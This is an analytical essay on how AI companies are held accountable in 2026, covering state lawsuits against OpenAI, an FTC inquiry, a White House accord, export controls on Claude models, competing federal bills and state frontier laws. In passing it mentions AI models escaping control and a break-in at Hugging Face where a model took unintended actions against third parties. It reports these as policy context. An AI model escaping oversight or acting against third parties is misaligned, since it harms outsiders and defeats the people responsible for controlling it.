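State governments can sue without finding a family willing to go to court. In October 2026 eight state attorneys general sued OpenAI, alleging that ChatGPT harms minors. *Leading the Future stumbles as pro-safety PACs gain ground* (Hashim and Irwin, 2026) reports that the attorneys general modelled the case on New Mexico's consumer protection suit against Meta. A consumer protection claim concerns what a company told consumers and how it treated them, so a state can usually win without proving that the product injured a particular child. The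 penalties normally go to the state, so an injured child would still need a separate claim to recover medical costs.

The FTC opened an industry-wide inquiry into harm to consumers in the summer. CBS News reported in October that the agency had sent subpoenas to Anthropic and OpenAI, and Axios reported later that month that it had demanded testimony from Anthropic's executives. The FTC can therefore make companies explain their conduct, which is a large part of accountability. Its power to penalize them is weaker, because it usually cannot fine a company for a first unfair or deceptive practice. It must first obtain an order and then show that the company violated it.

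The inquiry's independence is also open to doubt. Austin (2026) points out in *AI Governance Is Being Decided Now* that the FTC's chairman, Andrew Ferguson, attended the signing of a White House agreement with the companies and made the inquiry public the next morning. Days later, President Trump appointed him to a task force that manages the government's relations with the same companies. An FTC official said "we need to win this SI race absolutely", using the administration's term for AI. Critical researchers who want existing law enforced have to rely on officials who may not want to slow the companies down.

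### The White House accord

Company leaders, among them Amodei, Elon Musk and Mark Zuckerberg, signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence on 29 September. Reuters reported on 3 December that Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX had agreed to form internal safety teams and hire outside auditors by the end of the year. Minimum standards for the companies' internal controls are due by 31 January 2027, so the companies have to hire auditors a month before the deadline for the standards those auditors might apply.

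The accord is voluntary and, in its own words, "morally binding". A company that breaks it faces no set penalty and no tribunal. If the company had publicly promised consumers an audit and never held one, the FTC might be able to treat the promise as deceptive. A missed deadline would not be enough, because the FTC would have to show that the promise was likely to mislead consumers about something that mattered to them.

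Companies are still exposed to government punishment even without a set penalty. Shortly before the signing, Trump threatened to use "tremendous CRIMINAL and REGULATORY power" against developers that tried to slow AI down. Austin also reads the accord as close to an antitrust waiver, since it approves regular meetings at which the companies set safety standards. The administration could tolerate meetings whose results it likes and threaten prosecution over others. The administration dominates the companies in the republican philosophers' sense, and the public gains no right to an explanation from either side.

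OpenAI, Anthropic and Google are building a joint standards body, the Standards Authority for Frontier AI, that would coordinate pre-release testing and incident reporting. The companies say they modelled it on the body through which American stockbrokers regulate themselves, but no federal agency oversees the AI body. As Austin notes, self-regulation works for stockbrokers because a federal agency, the Securities and Exchange Commission, oversees it.

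### Government approval without a licensing law

The government has already delayed or restricted some models, although no statute requires a licence. On 12 June the Commerce Department imposed export controls on Claude Mythos 5 and Claude Fable 5. Four members of Congress from both parties asked which legal powers and technical tests the department had used (Office of Rep. Sam Liccardo, *Bipartisan Members of Congress Seek Transparency on Frontier AI Export Controls*, 2026). LawAI, a research institute on law and AI, accepted that the decision about Fable might have been wise, but objected that officials had improvised with powers never designed for frontier models and had given Anthropic no due process.

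At the government's request, OpenAI then released GPT-5.6 only to a small group of partners. It released the model more widely in July, once the administration agreed. The Center for American Progress, a left-leaning think tank, argues that this made government approval a regular practice. In August, Senator Kirsten Gillibrand and four colleagues complained of unpredictable oversight and opaque standards (Office of Sen. Kirsten Gillibrand, *Gillibrand, Schiff, And Colleagues Press Trump Administration On Chaotic, Opaque Oversight*, 2026).

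Informal approval can stop a dangerous model quickly. But a developer cannot plan for criteria it has never seen, and outsiders cannot tell whether officials held back a model because it was dangerous or because they disliked its maker. These cases show that the executive branch already uses this power, so in debating licensing, Congress is now deciding whether to make it subject to rules, stated reasons and appeals.

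### Three bills and a leaked draft

Three proposed bills would each create a regulator in the Commerce Department and let the government block dangerous models. The Democrat Lori Trahan and the Republican Jay Obernolte introduced the FRONTIER Act in the House of Representatives on 23 July. Trahan has since revised it, and Obernolte has not formally joined the new version. Three House members, one of them the Republican Celeste Maloy, outlined the SAFE AI Act on 19 November, and Senator Adam Schiff introduced the MONITOR Act on 3 December. *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) compares the three bills.

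Anthropic had meanwhile circulated its own draft bill, which Politico published in October. *Anthropic’s weak AI bill undermines its ‘safety first’ approach* (Hashim, 2026) describes the bill's main terms.

| | FRONTIER Act | MONITOR Act | SAFE AI Act | Anthropic's draft |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Harms covered | Catastrophic risk | Dangers from the most advanced models | Threats to public safety, infrastructure and national security | Catastrophic risk |
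| Approval before release | No general licence | Required | Government tests first and can block release | Not required |
| Evaluators | Independent organisations | Independent organisations | Government staff inside the companies | Organisations that certify themselves |
| Stronger state laws | Stay in force | Stay in force | Stay in force | Many lose their force |

The July version of FRONTIER covered models whose training took more than 10²⁶ operations, ten times the EU's threshold for systemic risk, according to the Office of Rep. Lori Trahan's *Section-by-Section Summary* (2026). It defined a catastrophe as at least 50 deaths or serious injuries, or $1 billion in property damage, from one incident. The incident also had to involve a model helping with a weapon, committing a serious crime without human oversight, or escaping control.

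The heaviest duties applied to developers with more than $5 billion in revenue and at least $10 billion in spending on AI development over three years. They had to hire a government-licensed auditor to judge whether their precautions made a model's expected benefits outweigh its catastrophic risk. Critical researchers' usual question about who benefits and who bears the risk applies here, because a model could meet this standard even if the benefits went to its owners and the risk fell on other people.

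If an auditor found an imminent catastrophic risk, it would have 72 hours to refer the case to the Commerce Secretary, who could suspend the model. A provisional order would last 45 days and a final one 90, unless the Secretary made a new finding. The company could ask for a quick hearing, at which the Secretary would have to justify the order. Ignoring an order could cost $10 million per violation per day, or $3.65 billion over a year. Breaking the audit rules could cost $1 million a day, or $365 million a year, which a developer that spends tens of billions might be able to afford.

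Anthropic's draft would make a model much harder to block, because the Commerce Department would have to persuade a federal court, which would decide without deferring to the department or the evaluators. The court would have to consider how blocking the model might harm the developer, its users and the public. Nathan Calvin of the campaign group Encode objected that the draft did not tell the court to weigh the harm of leaving the model available. Courts are a good check on an administration that threatens companies, but under FRONTIER that check comes after a temporary order has taken the model offline. Hashim acknowledges that the draft was better than FRONTIER on companies' security and on the dangers of automated AI research.

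The SAFE AI Act goes furthest. Its evaluators would test a model before the developer used it internally, so the law would cover unreleased models like those in the break-ins, which the EU may be unable to regulate. The regulator could limit how fast a developer's models improve or how much computing goes into them, and could require human oversight of AI research. The bill would also make developers liable for unintended actions that their models take against third parties, as in Hugging Face's case. Violations would bring civil penalties, according to the Office of Rep. Sara Jacobs' *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation* (2026).

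### What counts as a catastrophe under state law

States already have laws on frontier models. California's SB 53 requires the largest developers to publish a safety framework and a report on each new frontier model, and to report serious incidents to state officials. Brookings' *What is California's AI safety law* puts the law's threshold for catastrophic risk at more than 50 deaths or more than $1 billion in damage. New York's legislature first passed the RAISE Act with a threshold of 100 deaths or serious injuries, or $1 billion in damage. The governor then negotiated amendments that brought it close to California's law. Illinois has passed a similar law, SB 315, which adds independent audits.

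Thresholds like these determine whose injuries the laws cover. FRONTIER's July version counted injuries per incident, so a chatbot that seriously injured 1,000 children one at a time would never have reached the threshold of 50. The break-in at Hugging Face was not a catastrophe under this definition either, although the developer would have had to report a loss of control. Grok's pictures and Ana's wrong benefit refusal fall outside these laws altogether. Legislators have reasons for the limit, since a regulator with a few dozen engineers cannot investigate every bad answer. But frontier laws with this limit can't replace the liability claims and consumer protection suits that critical researchers want, and redress for most of the harms in those researchers' examples depends on existing law.

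### Testing the capture argument

Gebru's charge of regulatory capture needs a test that companies could pass. Capture would be a good explanation of a rule if companies supplied its text or its central demand, legislators kept it over the objections of the people it should protect, and it burdened newcomers more than those companies. A rule that companies fought and could not stop counts against capture, as does heavy spending that gains them nothing. A company's support for a rule proves little either way, because companies sometimes support good rules.

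| Case | What leading companies wanted | Result |
|---|---|---|
| California's SB 1047, a stricter forerunner of SB 53 (2024) | OpenAI, Google and Meta opposed it | The governor vetoed it |
| New York's RAISE Act (2025) | Industry groups lobbied against it | It became law, but the maximum first fine fell from $10 million to $1 million |
| Ten-year federal ban on state AI rules (2025) | Many companies supported it; Anthropic opposed it | The Senate removed it by 99 votes to 1 |
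| Export controls on two Claude models (2026) | Anthropic wanted to sell the models | The government imposed the controls |
| Anthropic's draft bill (2026) | A federal law that overrides many state laws | Anthropic promised to revise it, and the three later bills keep stronger state laws |

The veto and the smaller fines are consistent with strong corporate influence, although governors also had their own reasons. Both weakened regulation, but neither created a barrier to new companies, which is the kind of capture George Stigler described and critics suspected when OpenAI supported licensing in 2023. Anthropic's 2026 draft contains no licensing requirement, so at least one leading developer is no longer asking for the rule that critics thought would protect it.

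Anthropic's draft is the clearest attempt by a company to write rules in its own favour. Evaluators would not need a licence, and the Commerce Department could never set standards for them or define what makes a model safe. Charlie Bullock of LawAI predicted that auditors would compete to offer "the least bothersome audits". The draft would also stop state courts and legislatures from suspending a model because of catastrophic risk. After the leak, Anthropic's head of federal affairs said the wording on state law was "not precise enough". The company has also supported some rules that constrain it. Amodei had earlier called the ten-year ban on state rules "too blunt", and Anthropic had asked Congress to make developers disclose their testing methods, according to Biometric Update's *Bill before Congress would push federal oversight into frontier AI*.

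The evidence from election spending is also mixed. Leading the Future, a political fund opposed to most AI regulation, started in 2025 with more than $100 million from the investment firm Andreessen Horowitz, OpenAI's president Greg Brockman and others. By mid-October 2026 it had spent $28.4 million, including $8.2 million to oppose Alex Bores, who sponsored the RAISE Act. Bores lost his race for Congress, but the winner, Micah Lasher, has endorsed "aggressive federal regulation" of AI companies. Brockman withdrew a $25 million donation after OpenAI's staff objected, and the fund received no new donations between July and September.

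Funds that support stricter rules have also grown, and some of their money comes from the industry too. Anthropic backs Public First, which gave another $3 million to support Scott Wiener, the California legislator behind SB 1047 and SB 53. Staff at OpenAI and Anthropic have donated as well. Hashim and Irwin conclude that voters' desire for regulation has overwhelmed the spending against it. They may be right about the 2026 elections, but AI companies disagree with one another, and voters may still have to choose between candidates whom different companies prefer.

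So the evidence supports a narrower claim than Gebru's. Companies have weakened or delayed several laws, and the White House accord leaves much of their regulation to them, which is the self-policing she objects to, but they have not controlled the bills now before Congress. The Washington Examiner's *The pitfalls facing the bipartisan AI regulation bill* reported that Trump officials also sought a federal law overriding state rules, and that the conservative Republican Chip Roy called the idea a "non-starter". Congress has refused what a company, the White House and much of the industry wanted, so capture is at most incomplete. But introducing a bill is easier than passing one, and companies will have further chances to influence the text in committee and later the regulator's detailed rules.

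### Accountability without protecting incumbents

If developers choose and pay private auditors, an auditor who finds too many problems may lose the next contract. Rating agencies had a similar incentive before 2008 to please the banks whose securities they rated. FRONTIER's July version was meant to limit this problem through licences and a yearly report by Congress's audit office on whether the auditors remained independent. According to IAPP's *A view from DC*, its June forerunner would have given the auditors a liability shield. That would have removed another reason for them to be careful.

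The Institute for Security and Technology's *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026) suggests that government staff could assess about five leading developers faster and more independently than a new private industry could. The framework it discusses requires the government to test a model before release but doesn't let it block the release, and the developer may go ahead if the tests run late. If the regulator had too few engineers to finish on time, developers could release models before testing was complete. Government evaluators can also come under political pressure, as the White House's wish to win an AI race suggests. If state attorneys general could see the reports and enforce the fines, as FRONTIER's July version allowed, no single administration could quietly drop a case.

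Of the three bills' proposals, licensing carries the greatest risk of favouring incumbents. Suppose an application costs $20 million a year in tests, lawyers and staff. That is 0.2% of revenue for a developer that earns $10 billion, and 40% for one that earns $50 million. Slow approval also hurts newcomers more, because they have no older models to sell while they wait. Congress can avoid most of this by exempting small developers unless their models have specific dangerous abilities, and by charging fees in proportion to revenue. The SAFE AI Act's power to limit the pace of progress needs similar care, because if every developer may improve its models by only a fixed amount each year, whoever is ahead when the limit begins stays ahead.

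Self-regulation by the largest companies protects incumbents even more than public licensing would. A newcomer refused a licence could ask the regulator for reasons and challenge the decision in court. But if three competitors write the industry's testing standards and customers come to expect them, a newcomer has to follow its rivals' rules and may have nobody to appeal to.

Liability needs no advance permission and gives victims a forum of their own. But in 2025 Senator Cynthia Lummis proposed shielding developers from certain lawsuits if they disclosed how they trained and specified their models, according to VentureBeat's *Senator’s RISE Act would require AI developers to list training data* (2025). Disclosure alone is not accountability in Bovens's sense, and giving up lawsuits in exchange for it would remove one of the few ways people like Maya can question a developer under oath.

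Combining the SAFE AI Act's evaluators and liability rule with FRONTIER's short suspension orders and quick hearings would come closest to Bovens's definition of accountability. Public officials could question a developer before anyone was hurt, the developer could contest their decision, and third parties could claim compensation for harm done by its models. The bill still offers little to someone whose injury results from neither a catastrophe nor an attack by a model.

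The current Congress ends in early January 2027, and any bill that has not passed by then must be reintroduced. Most of the SAFE AI Act's measures would begin 18 months after it became law, although the Commerce Secretary could issue emergency orders almost at once. Even if the new Congress passed the act in January 2027, most of its rules would not apply until the summer of 2028. Until then, courts, attorneys general and the FTC will have to deal with most harms, whichever bill succeeds.
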